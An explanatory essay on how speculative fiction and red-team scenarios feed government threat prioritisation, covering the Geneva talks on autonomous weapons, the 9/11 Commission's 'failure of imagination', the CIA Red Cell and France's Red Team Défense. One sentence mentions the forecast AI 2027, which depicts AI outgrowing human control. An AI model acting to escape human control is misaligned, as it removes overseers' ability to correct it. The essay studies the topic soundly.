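# Speculative fiction as an input to government threat anticipation and arms control

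## Kinds of speculative fiction that reach governments, and the talks on autonomous weapons

Speculative fiction tells invented stories about possible futures in novels, films, comics and written scenarios. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and diplomats use these stories to think about threats that have not yet appeared. Campaigners use them to argue for laws against those threats before anyone is harmed.

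No government can prepare for every threat it can name, so officials have to decide which ones get attention, money and legislation first, a process called threat prioritisation. A story gives one threat characters, a date and a chain of events, while the others remain lines in a briefing. This could make officials better or worse at ranking threats. The effect matters for AI because many of the dangers people expect from it have no track record for estimating their likelihood, and invented accounts are used in its place.

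### Who writes the stories, and for whom

Officials find commercial fiction as the public does, by buying books and cinema tickets. A well-known example is *Ghost Fleet*, a 2015 novel by P. W. Singer and August Cole about a war between the United States and China in the Pacific. The armed forces sometimes pass such books on. In the Institute for Future Conflict's *Imagine and Adapt* (2026), Matt Gallagher, a novelist in residence at the US Air Force Academy, recommends *Ghost Fleet* and seven other titles, and mentions assigning one of the eight to cadets. Commercial authors need a plot that holds readers, and a war that ends early does not provide one.

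Armed forces also commission stories. Useful fiction, or FICINT (short for "fictional intelligence"), is fiction written to inform defence planning and based on researched technology and trends. France's defence ministry, for example, asked a group of science-fiction writers and illustrators called Red Team Défense to imagine the threats of 2030 to 2060. The US Army's cyber institute has run workshops in threatcasting, a method in which groups write short stories about future threats and then work backwards to find ways to prevent them. Some writers do both commercial and commissioned work. Singer and Cole, for instance, went on to found a company called Useful Fiction. The customer chooses the subject of a commissioned story, so a navy is likely to ask for stories about the sea.

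A red cell is a small official unit that challenges accepted analysis, often by imagining an adversary's plans. The CIA set up its Red Cell within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its members write for a few readers inside government, and even an unlikely scenario succeeds if it makes those readers question the accepted view.

Advocacy films are made openly to win support for a policy. *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film about tiny drones that hunt people down, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wanted a ban on such weapons. Some written forecasts also take the form of stories. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes, mostly month by month, how AI might outgrow human control. Forecasters commit to dates and events, so readers can later score their accuracy. *Ghost Fleet* can't be scored in the same way because it was never offered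 as a prediction.

Some scenarios don't fit neatly into these categories. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes realistic battlefield situations involving autonomous weapons, with questions about the law of war attached. The scenarios are meant to give delegates from different countries the same imaginary case to discuss when they disagree about the law, rather than to forecast or campaign. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina think this will help most where a government has little modelling capacity of its own. The compendium is closest to commissioned fiction, but written for diplomats.

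### Autonomous weapons and the treaty talks in Geneva

Those diplomats meet in the forum where the argument about fiction and arms control has run longest. They discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A drone launched to look for tanks is autonomous if it chooses which tanks to attack, but a drone steered by a remote pilot is not.

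Governments needed more than a decade to agree on their own version of that sentence. In September 2026 their experts settled on defining an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without a human operator intervening, with loss of life as the result. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair then explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for. The chair added that people planning an attack have chosen the target if they pick out a particular formation, but that a system still meets the definition if they name only a category and it decides which objects within that category to attack.

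Aurel Sari doubts that this settles much in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station that feeds data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The final wording requires only that the parts operate together. The chair held that the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts it, and describes a network in which one sensor finds the target, another confirms it and a third node fires, with the roles shifting from one attack to the next. Nobody could say in advance which combination was the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026), had urged states in August to keep the draft definition, which it considered workable.

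A definition of this kind also gives some threats priority over others. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted that an earlier draft would not cover AI software that recommends targets to human officers, of the kind Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Diplomats in Geneva therefore spend their time on weapons that select their own targets, which are also the kind film-makers favour.

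The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty through which states ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. It has a general framework and five protocols, each on a type of weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* (2017), a protocol binds only the states that ratify it, and the treaty has no means of verification or enforcement. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) cites as a case of states outlawing a weapon before anyone used it. That protocol gives hope to people who want weapons regulated before they cause harm.

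The treaty had 127 parties in June 2024 (UNODA, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories*, 2024), while the UN General Assembly had 193 members. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan are all parties. States outside the treaty, international organisations and civil society groups can attend as observers, though SIPRI's researchers report that some governments have tried to keep campaigners out of certain sessions.

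Since 2017 the parties have sent delegates to a Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons. The group drafts and recommends but does not make law. In 2018 and 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles. In 2023 the parties gave it the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts were to write the parts of a document that might or might not become a treaty. The Dutch chair kept a "rolling text" and revised it between sessions until the group adopted a final version on 4 September 2026. The next step was up to the parties, at a review conference that November.

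Every one of these steps needs consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for campaigners, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text by September 2026. Supporters could build on a bloc that large under a two-thirds rule like the General Assembly's, but in the CCW a single state can block it. When the parties met in November, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal force is unsettled. States can also join a consensus while still disagreeing, as Türkiye did in September when it put on record that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

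In the rule's defense, SIPRI researchers note that an agreement without the large military powers would have limited effect, and that few other forums remain where those powers still discuss arms control. States that lose patience can negotiate elsewhere, as Norway and others did in 2007 when they began negotiating a ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW. They adopted the treaty in May 2008 without the United States, Russia or China.

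A film or scenario about autonomous weapons does not change a CCW text by winning over the public, or even a hundred governments. It has to persuade the most reluctant state in the talks, or else persuade the majority to negotiate in another forum.

### Noticed, changed, improved

People who praise or blame a story tend to combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that officials noticed the story, that it changed a decision, and that the decision was better for it.

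A quotation in a speech, a screening, a reading list or a slide can prove that officials noticed a story, but it may show very little else. The political scientist Charli Carpenter watched the first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and described it in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). One expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* to announce that he would be objective and would not demonise the weapons. He used the film against the weapons' opponents, whom it was supposed to help.

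Showing that a story changed a decision requires showing what officials would have done without it, and dates alone cannot do this. During the experts' last session in 2026, UNIDIR held four morning workshops on its invented scenarios, open to all delegates, and the group adopted its report the day after the last one. But the chair had circulated a draft of the report on 7 July, weeks before the first workshop, and a rolling text had existed since 2024. Evidence of influence would be a change between the July draft and the final report that could be traced to something a delegate worked out over a scenario. The chair said the best-documented change, the removal of "functionally integrated", was made because delegations understood the term in different ways.

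Minutes and successive drafts are good evidence of a story's influence. So is testimony from officials with no stake in the story's reputation, unlike its author or the office that commissioned it, though officials who admire a story may have agreed with it beforehand. The cleanest method is to expose some people to a story and not others. Carpenter reports that a 2013 national survey at the University of Massachusetts came close. Americans gave their views on autonomous weapons, and half of them first answered questions about films they had seen, including *Terminator*. Neither having seen the film nor being reminded of it made a significant difference to support for the weapons. This is decent evidence against the claim that Hollywood created the public's dislike of killer robots. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a survey question is only slight exposure to fiction, nearly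 everyone has absorbed some *Terminator* whether or not they have watched it, and the respondents were members of the public who don't allocate government budgets.

Judging whether a story improved a decision requires a standard independent of the story. When a threat arrives, one can ask whether officials who had read the story were readier than those who had not. This is harder when the threat never arrives, because a ban that works keeps the weapon from appearing and makes the story that prompted it look like a false alarm. The blinding-laser protocol may have prevented a horror, or armies may have had little use for the weapon anyway. Threat prioritisation also compares threats with one another, so a ministry can make a sensible decision about drones and still end up with a worse ranking if it took the time from something more urgent. Any claim of improvement has to count the stories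 that misled officials as well as those that came true.

### Four views of the practice

Some people argue that officials need help imagining threats. They often borrow the phrase "failure of imagination" from the 9/11 Commission, which applied it to officials who did not take seriously an attack they could have conceived. Gallagher holds this view and cites H. G. Wells, who wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, and William Gibson, who coined "cyberspace" long before most people had internet access. Both are fair examples, but Gallagher chose them knowing how things turned out, and as a novelist he has a stake in the argument. The view depends on whether officials who miss a threat lack the idea of it, which a novelist can supply, or have the idea and do not believe it.

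Campaigners argue that they have to picture the harm autonomous weapons could do, because a weapon nobody has yet used has left no victims to photograph. They disagree about how much fiction to use, and whether the attention a frightening film attracts outweighs the credibility it loses them. Carpenter found that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in 2013, chose its name partly because the press was already using *Terminator* references and the comparison was unavoidable. Its members then kept science fiction out of the conference room, spoke to diplomats of "meaningful human control", and adopted a friendly robot as a mascot. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against autonomous weapons, released the film *Slaughterbots*.

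A third camp, which includes UNIDIR's researchers, holds that detailed scenarios make people think more precisely. Two governments can agree that a weapon must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and discover that they mean different things by this only when a scenario puts a village beside the road. On this view, scenarios are useful because they require people to specify who does what, in which order and with which equipment, and their vividness is a side effect. The exercise works only if participants are prepared to change a plan or a legal opinion when the scenario goes badly.

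The view opposed to all of these is that stories mislead. People who hold it cite the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it. If a plot needs five things to happen, and each has a four-in-five chance given the ones before, the whole plot has about one chance in three, yet each added detail makes it more convincing. They also object to fictional evidence, which is treating events in a story as if they were data about the world. In Geneva in 2014 the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who defends autonomous weapons, accused the campaigners of relying on "pathos" and "hype", and a journalist, Keith Wagstaff, asked whether the alarm might hold back technology that could save lives. Critics of this kind need only show that the danger in a story drew attention away from a likelier one, not that it is unreal.

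## Red cells and the "failure of imagination" before 11 September 2001

The belief that officials need help imagining threats draws much of its authority from the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The Commission found that several agencies had thought of an aircraft being used as a weapon, and its argument is about what those agencies did next. People who quote the finding about imagination often take it to mean that nobody in government had thought of such an attack.

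### What officials had already thought of

In August 1998 US intelligence agencies received a report that some Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. A month later they circulated a claim by someone who had walked into an American consulate in East Asia that there was a plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into a US city. They could not corroborate either report. Also in 1998, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would have to ask the president for rules of engagement and had no mechanism for doing so, and the exercise ended without a solution.

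Other officials considered the idea and set it aside. In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US air travel, listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the things Osama bin Laden's organisation, al-Qaeda, might attempt. They judged it unlikely because they expected al-Qaeda to want to bargain for the release of prisoners, which a suicide attack would not allow. Planners at NORAD, the military command that guards North American airspace, proposed including a scenario in an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped it as unrealistic and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

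Before the attacks, analysts and planners were doing their jobs properly, but their routines gave them no reason to look for a rare catastrophe. An analyst who expects the next hijacking to resemble the last one will nearly always be right, and nobody punishes a planner for leaving out an event that never happens. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001, so a ranking of threats by past deaths would have put it low. A few months before the attacks, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center wrote that it would be a mistake to organise counterterrorism around "catastrophic" attacks, because most terrorism was of a lesser kind. That was correct about most terrorism, but ranking threats by experience fails when one rare attack kills more people than all the others together.

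The commissioners therefore wanted a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". In the decades after Pearl Harbor, intelligence officers had developed a method for avoiding surprise, which was to imagine how an enemy might attack, list the signs that such an attack was coming, collect intelligence on those signs, and build defences against the worst possibilities. Nobody at the Counterterrorist Center applied this method to aircraft. The commissioners believed that if someone had, an analyst playing the enemy would soon have seen that al-Qaeda's hardest problem was finding a large-jet pilot who was willing to die, and that suspicious people taking flying lessons were the sign to watch for. In July 2001 the FBI produced a report on possible terrorists seeking aircraft training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved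 suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's leaders heard about the arrest in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on warning because nobody had decided beforehand that flying lessons mattered.

The commissioners mention fiction at one point, writing that Clarke, who had worried about aircraft since the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, attributed his concern "more to Tom Clancy novels" than to warnings from the intelligence agencies. They named no title, but Clancy's *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a pilot flying an airliner into the US Capitol. Clarke tried to arrange air defences for the Olympics, and later warned of the danger to the White House and the 2001 G8 summit in Genoa. The commissioners add that he "did not, or could not" press for better defences against hijackers in general. A week before the attacks, he asked Condoleezza Rice, the national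 security adviser, to picture the day after a strike that had killed "hundreds" of Americans. Clarke had the right weapon in mind but underestimated the scale of the attack, which killed nearly 3,000 people.

### How the CIA's Red Cell works

Before the attacks, the CIA did little to question its own assumptions about terrorism. Its inspector general later found that the Counterterrorist Center's assessments group had produced only one piece of "alternative analysis", the agency's term for work that challenges an accepted view, and the group's analysts recalled having no time for more. Micah Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 people for his 2015 book *Red Team*, describes the Red Cell's founding in an article that the blog Isegoria reproduces at length. Around midnight on 12 September 2001, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told two senior colleagues that he wanted to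 hear things others did not tell him and to make senior officials uncomfortable. The Red Cell existed by the next morning. Tenet chose the name because it sounded alluring and conspiratorial.

The founders left out terrorism specialists on purpose. The first six to ten members, by Zenko's count, included junior and senior CIA analysts, a case officer, a National Security Agency analyst and only one Middle East specialist. Zenko explains the choice by saying that experts know a subject in such detail that they are the least likely to notice a break in its pattern. When Zenko described the unit to students in *Red Team*, a recorded Council on Foreign Relations conference call, it had 12 or 13 members. They came from offices across the intelligence agencies, stayed about two years and then returned to their old work.

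Members choose their own questions. Mark Henshaw, who spent three years in the unit and writes novels about CIA analysts, recalled in WORLD's *Red Cell insider* that they wrote only about terrorism for roughly the first year, until Tenet told them to cover everything the agency looked at. An ordinary CIA paper has to go through the other offices that follow its subject, which can object to whatever departs from their own line, but the Red Cell skips this step. Its memos run to about three pages and carry a special stamp so that nobody mistakes them for the agency's considered judgement. In an early one, "The View from Usama's Cave", members speculated about what bin Laden might be thinking, and in another they considered how he might try to wreck the American economy. The CIA has tried to time the memos to the president's schedule because, as Zenko said at the Council on Foreign Relations,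 officials will not read about a problem that does not worry them that day.

In August 2010 WikiLeaks published one of these memos in full. The CIA Red Cell's *What If Foreigners See the United States as an “Exporter of Terrorism”?* (2010) starts from a threat that was then widely discussed, Islamist groups' recruitment of Americans for attacks at home, and considers what would happen if other countries came to see Americans as the danger. Its examples include David Headley, a Pakistani-American who scouted targets for the 2008 attack on Mumbai, which killed more than 160 people; Baruch Goldstein, a doctor from New York who killed 29 Palestinians in a mosque in Hebron in 1994; and Irish-Americans who sent money to the Irish Republican Army for decades.

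The memo next explains why terrorists would want American recruits, who carry US passports, arouse little suspicion abroad and are easy to reach online. It then suggests that governments that had been handing over suspects to Washington might ask for Americans in return, and stop cooperating if Washington refused. In the extreme case, a foreign service might secretly seize a suspect on American soil. As a warning of what was already possible, the memo cites the arrest warrants Italy issued in 2005 for US agents who had abducted an Egyptian cleric.

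The memo is very thin as fiction, with no characters or plot. It contains no probabilities or recommendations, and most of its facts were already public. It offers a change of viewpoint, in which an official used to demanding suspects from other countries sees other countries make the same demand of Washington.

Journalists thought little of the Red Cell memo that WikiLeaks published in 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Secret’ CIA memo on WikiLeaks is not very revelatory* (2010) compared it to the musings of a think tank, and Boing Boing's *Wikileaks publishes CIA "Red Cell" memo* (2010) quoted Spencer Ackerman of *Wired* on its "time-wasting obviousness". The CIA responded, according to The Register's *Wikileaks publishes secret CIA memo* (2010), that Red Cell papers are meant to provoke thought and present different points of view. That is a fair description, but the memo could not fail by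 that standard. Reporters were not the intended readers, so their reaction is weak evidence of whether it was useful, and no public evidence connects the memo to a decision.

Testimony about the unit as a whole has the same gap. Zenko interviewed CIA directors, national security advisers and defence secretaries, and reported that they all loved the Red Cell because it made them think differently. Philip Mudd, who helped run the Counterterrorist Center when the unit began, did not object to the memos but kept asking, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" Richard Haass, who was in the State Department at the time, suggested to Zenko on stage that readers can dismiss a paper once it is labelled contrarian. Zenko conceded that readers do get used to the contrarianism.

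Zenko concluded from his interviews that a red team fails without a senior official who visibly cares about its work. It also has to be close enough to the organisation to understand it but distant enough not to absorb its habits, and the organisation's leaders have to be willing to hear bad news and act on it. Henshaw agrees about the senior protector and adds that, without one, pressure from the rest of the agency has at times weakened the CIA's unit. Experts who have ruled out a possibility after 20 years of study resent an outsider who raises it again with their boss. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, is harsher, arguing that the intelligence agencies tolerate red cells and similar projects only as long as they disrupt nothing. According to *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, a study on the CIA's website, William Colby proposed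 an official mechanism for challenging analysis after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war surprised the agencies, but it was never put in place.

The best evidence for the Red Cell's usefulness is its work before the 2011 raid that killed bin Laden. In his teaching notes at the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko counts its alternative analyses from that period as a success. The analysts were testing a narrow estimate, that bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan, for a president about to decide whether to act on it. That task was very different from writing "The View from Usama's Cave".

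### Novelists and screenwriters

In 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security phoned the thriller writer Brad Meltzer to recruit him for its Analytic Red Cell. In *Heroes For A Day*, Meltzer recalls thinking the call was a prank. According to *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2009), a blog's summary of a *Washington Post* report from June 2004, the programme typically gathered about 20 people for a day in leased offices near Washington and split them into small groups, each with its own question. Guests included futurists, philosophers, software programmers and a pop musician.

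*Novel Approach*, by Marisa Katz in The New Republic, includes Meltzer's description of a session. The group had a chemist, a psychologist, a Secret Service officer and some intelligence staff. Officials named a target and asked the group how they would attack it. Meltzer offered the craziest plan he could think of, the Secret Service officer moved it to a spot with weaker security, and the chemist replaced a chemical that would have dispersed in the air. This is a better design than having a novelist work alone, because each specialist removed something impossible from the plot. The finished plan was more plausible than Meltzer's first idea, but nobody had asked whether a terrorist was likely to try it.

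The critics Katz cites concentrate on that omission. Marc Sageman, who studied al-Qaeda's networks, declined invitations to such exercises because he thought the participants had overactive imaginations. Fawaz Gerges, who had interviewed convicted militants, found them far less strategic than participants in the exercises assumed, and one of the men behind the assassination of Egypt's president Anwar Sadat told him how amateurish the plot had been. Steve Simon, a former National Security Council official, likened the sessions to Rorschach tests, in which people see their own fears in an inkblot. Katz concludes that the less officials know about an enemy, the more likely imagination is to mislead them. The department's red team director, Jon Nowick, had cited the same ignorance as the reason for the programme: "We paint a picture where there are no dots to connect."

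A long list of ideas can also mislead. In *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2009) pointed out that people who see a list of 12 risks judge the total danger to be higher than people who see a list of three. If writers come up with 137 risks, readers will raise their estimate even if they find the number absurd. Schneier still thought that brainstorming could produce new insights, and preferred that writers help officials think differently about security.

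There is little evidence of results. *How Creative Thinking Could Help Prevent the Next 9/11* (Roll Call, 2016) quotes Brad Thor, another thriller writer who took part, praising the programme as aggressive and forward-thinking, but this is a participant's view of its boldness. Katz describes how a session ran but names no security measure that came out of one.

The US Army's meetings with Hollywood are better documented, though the record ends at an office in Washington. In October 2001 about 30 film and television people met Army officials in Los Angeles at the Institute for Creative Technologies, an Army-funded research centre at the University of Southern California. TheWrap's *Inside the Pentagon’s Secret Post-9/11 Summit With Hollywood A-Listers* lists Oliver Stone, David Fincher and the director of *Grease* among the guests. A. Michael Andrews, then the Army's chief scientist, said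 he wanted them to invent plots that might expose a weakness in the country's defences. James Korris, the institute's creative director, recalled that they spent much of the first evening discussing bin Laden's personality and motives, as writers would with a new character. The group met again a few weeks later.

Korris wrote up the ideas, and he and Andrews took the report to Wayne Downing, the deputy national security adviser responsible for combating terrorism. Downing was polite, but Andrews does not think he asked any questions, and Korris has "no idea what he ended up doing with it". The report is still secret, so nobody outside government can compare it with later plots or precautions. Korris believes that several of the ideas ended up in films.

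The institute gave a different account at the time. ABC News' *Government Consults Brains Behind Die Hard, MacGyver* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that the meeting "was not a reaction to the recent events"; she added that similar meetings had taken place before. Film-makers had worked at the institute since soon after it opened in 1999, mostly on simulators for training soldiers, according to a spokesman in Miami New Times' *Reel War*. But Andrews called the meeting, and his account fits Fox News' *Army Looks to Hollywood for Scenarios*, which reported that October that the writers' task was to invent terrorist plots and ways to stop them.

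### Whether more imagination would have helped

Another red team found weaknesses in airport security years before the attacks. From the mid-1990s the FAA employed six or seven people to smuggle weapons and explosives past airport screeners, and they consistently succeeded, as Zenko recounted in another talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. Their leader, Bogdan Dzakovic, reported the failures to his superiors, who could do little more than send airlines a letter or a small fine, and arbitration then cut the fines to almost nothing. A few months before September 2001, a test with a local television station showed the same weaknesses at Logan airport in Boston, from which two of the hijacked planes later took off. Zenko thinks that fixing the problems would have improved security but might not have prevented the attacks. The officials who ignored Dzakovic did not need fiction to learn of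 these weaknesses, because they already had the test results.

The political scientist Amy Zegart believes this was the general pattern. Her article *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies*, in *International Security*, presents evidence that policymakers knew about the terrorist threat and the need to reorganise the agencies, but could not get the reforms that successive official studies had recommended. In *Spying Blind*, she blames resistance inside the agencies, the self-interest of politicians and career officials, and the division of power within the US government. She counts 23 times when the CIA or FBI might have disrupted the plot.

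Her leading example, which she told at the Wilson Center, is about a delay in sharing information, not a failure of imagination. In January 2000 the CIA watched al-Qaeda members meet in Malaysia and learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a visa for the United States. It did not tell other agencies until 19 days before the attacks. By then al-Mihdhar had entered the country, obtained a driving licence and taken flying lessons. He was on the plane that hit the Pentagon. Intelligence officials had also ranked the threat correctly. According to Responsible Statecraft (2021), their annual assessment in early 2001 named international terrorism, and bin Laden's group in particular, as the greatest danger to the country's security.

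Richard Posner, a federal judge, doubted both the "failure of imagination" diagnosis and the proposed reforms. Kenneth Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, summarises Posner's view as pessimistic: governments have probably already reached the limit of what they can do to prevent serious surprise attacks, and reforms may solve some problems while worsening others. Clarke's testimony supports this argument. He told the commissioners that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of warnings. He also admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had adopted it at once.

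The commissioners have a reply to Zegart. They accepted that warnings existed and gave management a section of the same chapter, including the al-Mihdhar case. On imagination, they argued that a warning means something only to a person who already has a story it fits into. With better sharing, more people would have known of Moussaoui's arrest, but they too might have seen only a student pilot with extreme opinions. The commissioners also doubted that leaders had grasped the threat as fully as Zegart thinks. Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the commission they had understood that bin Laden was dangerous, yet the effort against al-Qaeda stayed far smaller than the one the United States had made to contain Serbia. In September 2001 Clarke was still asking Rice whether al-Qaeda was "a big deal".

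This reply supports part of the Commission's case, but not the part that recommends novelists. Of the four steps in the old method for avoiding surprise, officials had taken only the one that a storyteller can help with, which was thinking of the attack. They had done so in the Learjet exercise, the FAA's paper and the exercise that NORAD dropped. They had not listed the signs, told anyone to look for them or strengthened the defences, all of which need staff, money and somebody with the authority to give orders. The story of al-Mihdhar's visa suggests that the agencies would have struggled with these steps even with a perfect scenario. Scenarios also look more useful in hindsight, because the commissioners could follow the clues for one plot, while officials in 2001 would have needed a list of signs for every plot anyone had imagined. *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind* points out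 that not everyone accepts Zegart's emphasis on organisations, but the record on the use of aircraft as weapons mostly supports her.

Zegart has since extended the diagnosis to AI and other new technologies. In the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, written 20 years after the attacks, she argues that the agencies rebuilt themselves to fight terrorism and now have to adapt again, to dangers from AI, biotechnology and other advances. The CIA's Red Cell was still running that year and by then covered most regions and subjects, according to Peter Clement, a former senior manager of the agency's analysts. Its views on AI are likely to stay secret for a long time. The memo about exporting terrorism, written in February 2010, is due for declassification in February 2035, and on the same schedule a memo written in 2026 would remain secret until 2051.

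## Fiction written to order for armed forces

France's defence ministry hired a group of science-fiction writers and illustrators, called Red Team Défense, to invent threats for the years 2030 to 2060. The ministry published some of their work, whereas the CIA keeps its Red Cell's memos secret for decades. Outsiders can therefore follow a commissioned story from the choice of subject to the finished film, but the ministry has kept the conclusions officers drew secret.

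### How Red Team Défense worked

In July 2019 a French official report proposed a cell of four or five writers. Euronews' *French army turns to science fiction writers to imagine future threats* (2019) quoted a passage saying they would construct hypotheses "likely to upset the capability plan", the defence ministry's long-term plan for its forces and equipment. This was a demanding aim, and outsiders could in principle check it by seeing whether the plan changed.

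Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), who worked on the project, explained its reasoning in *La Red Team Défense*. A nuclear missile submarine takes more than 20 years to develop and then patrols for about 30, so one that engineers began designing in 2022 would have to cope with the wars of the 2070s. They conceded that most military forecasts have failed, citing a history of the US Army's attempts since 1945. Instead of forecasting, the project's writers would start from something officers considered unthinkable and follow its consequences to an extreme. The stories were supposed to widen the range of futures that officers would consider, whereas methods that assign probabilities try to narrow the uncertainty about the future.

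The Defence Innovation Agency, which the ministry created in 2018, ran the project with the general staff, the arms procurement directorate and the directorate for international relations and strategy. It hired Université PSL (Paris Sciences & Lettres) to recruit the writers and find experts to advise them. Emmanuel Chiva, then the agency's director, described the process to members of parliament in October 2021. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Mission d'information de la conférence des présidents sur la résilience nationale* (2021), is the fullest official account of it. About 1,200 people applied for a team of roughly ten. None of those chosen had military experience, and some kept their names secret.

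Fayet and Férey (2023), in *Imagining Beyond the Imaginary*, an assessment for the French Institute of International Relations, list four other teams: a Blue Team of ministry staff, a Purple Team of academics, a White Team of scientific advisers and a Black Team that coordinated the rest. They put the budget for the whole programme at more than €2 million. That is around 0.2% of the roughly €1 billion the agency expected to have to spend in 2022.

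Work ran in "seasons" of about a year. The writers proposed four themes, and the armed forces and the two directorates picked two. Designers then studied how films, games and books had pictured the subject, in one case by analysing tens of thousands of images, so that the writers could avoid the usual version. *Le programme Red Team de l'armée française* (Michaud, 2025) reports that the organisers called this "detoxifying" the writers from Hollywood's influence. The writers met scientists and officers, drafted a story set as late as 2060, and worked with designers on short films, illustrations and invented documents. The Blue Team then worked backwards from the story to about 2030 and asked which studies or projects the ministry should start now. The minister then saw the results and decided which stories to declassify.

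Chiva told the deputies that the Blue Team was there to steer the writers towards useful subjects, not to control or censor them. But Michaud reports that the writers had to press the military for permission to write about space, even though the ministry had named it as a major theme in 2019, along with AI and cybersecurity.

Those involved worried about plausibility. Roussié and colleagues argued that if officers do not find a story believable, they spend the meeting disputing whether it could happen and never discuss what to do. Nicolas Minvielle, one of the organisers, ruled out aliens because the general staff would not have paid for them. Chiva recalled that even without aliens, some officials objected that the ministry was not there to fund "Mickeys", or cartoons.

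The scientists could remove impossible things from a plot, but this did not rule out improbable ones. For a story about implants that instantly give people new skills, neuroscientists told the team that the technology was theoretically possible, which is little evidence that anyone will have it by 2060. One of the deputies, Thomas Gassilloud, asked Chiva whether the team tried to assess all threats or only the most probable ones. Chiva replied that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds only projects with more than an 80% chance of failing, and that after one season it was too early to draw general conclusions. He never explained how anyone would compare the likelihood of one story with another. The writers were not supposed to rank threats, so the Blue Team did, and its reasoning is secret.

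### "Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold"

This story, from the season presented in July 2021, is about what happens to an army when people no longer agree on what is real. In the official synopsis in Université PSL's *Red Team Defense*, people join "safe spheres", communities in which augmented reality changes what members see and hear to suit the group's beliefs. By 2040, 90% of Europeans belong to one, and people in the same street no longer share a common world.

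In 2045, a bioterrorist attack threatens Big City, which already has a crumbling government and damage from a once-in-a-century flood. Rival spheres spread garbled information and attack one another's reputations. The European Union orders French troops to evacuate some of the inhabitants in an operation called the Omanyd campaign. The soldiers cannot get reliable information, the people they have come to rescue defy them, and crowds at home protest against bringing back civilians who may be infected. After the evacuation, the army stays to help the authorities reduce the spheres' influence, and it takes several years to disable the worst spheres.

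Designers added a filmed testimony by a soldier back from the mission. Roussié and colleagues describe her distress at a battlefield overloaded with information, where she saw corpses and advertisements for a holiday paradise in the same field of view. The scene is a good invention because a briefing on "cognitive warfare", the military term for attacks on how people think and what they believe, would probably not lead an officer to ask who controls the advertisements in a soldier's headset.

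In the story, the armed forces must evacuate people who do not believe they are in danger and justify the operation to a public that sees a different version of it. Chiva said the story gave disinformation a concrete form and showed a broader threat than the ministry had expected. He hoped it would help the people responsible for countering disinformation to speed up some projects and drop others. When a deputy asked how the safe spheres could lead to studies in the present, Chiva answered that the responses were classified. He also told the hearing that disinformation worried him more than high-intensity war, though he agreed that the army had to prepare for such a war. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than five months later. The story may not have led Chiva to rank the two threats this way, but it did not test that ranking.

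The full plot is very unlikely because it needs the spheres, a failing government, a flood and a biological threat to coincide. Officers could still use it, since an evacuation can fail through mistrust alone. The danger is that they remember the whole story and plan for augmented reality in 2045, even though rumours on ordinary phones would cause much the same trouble.

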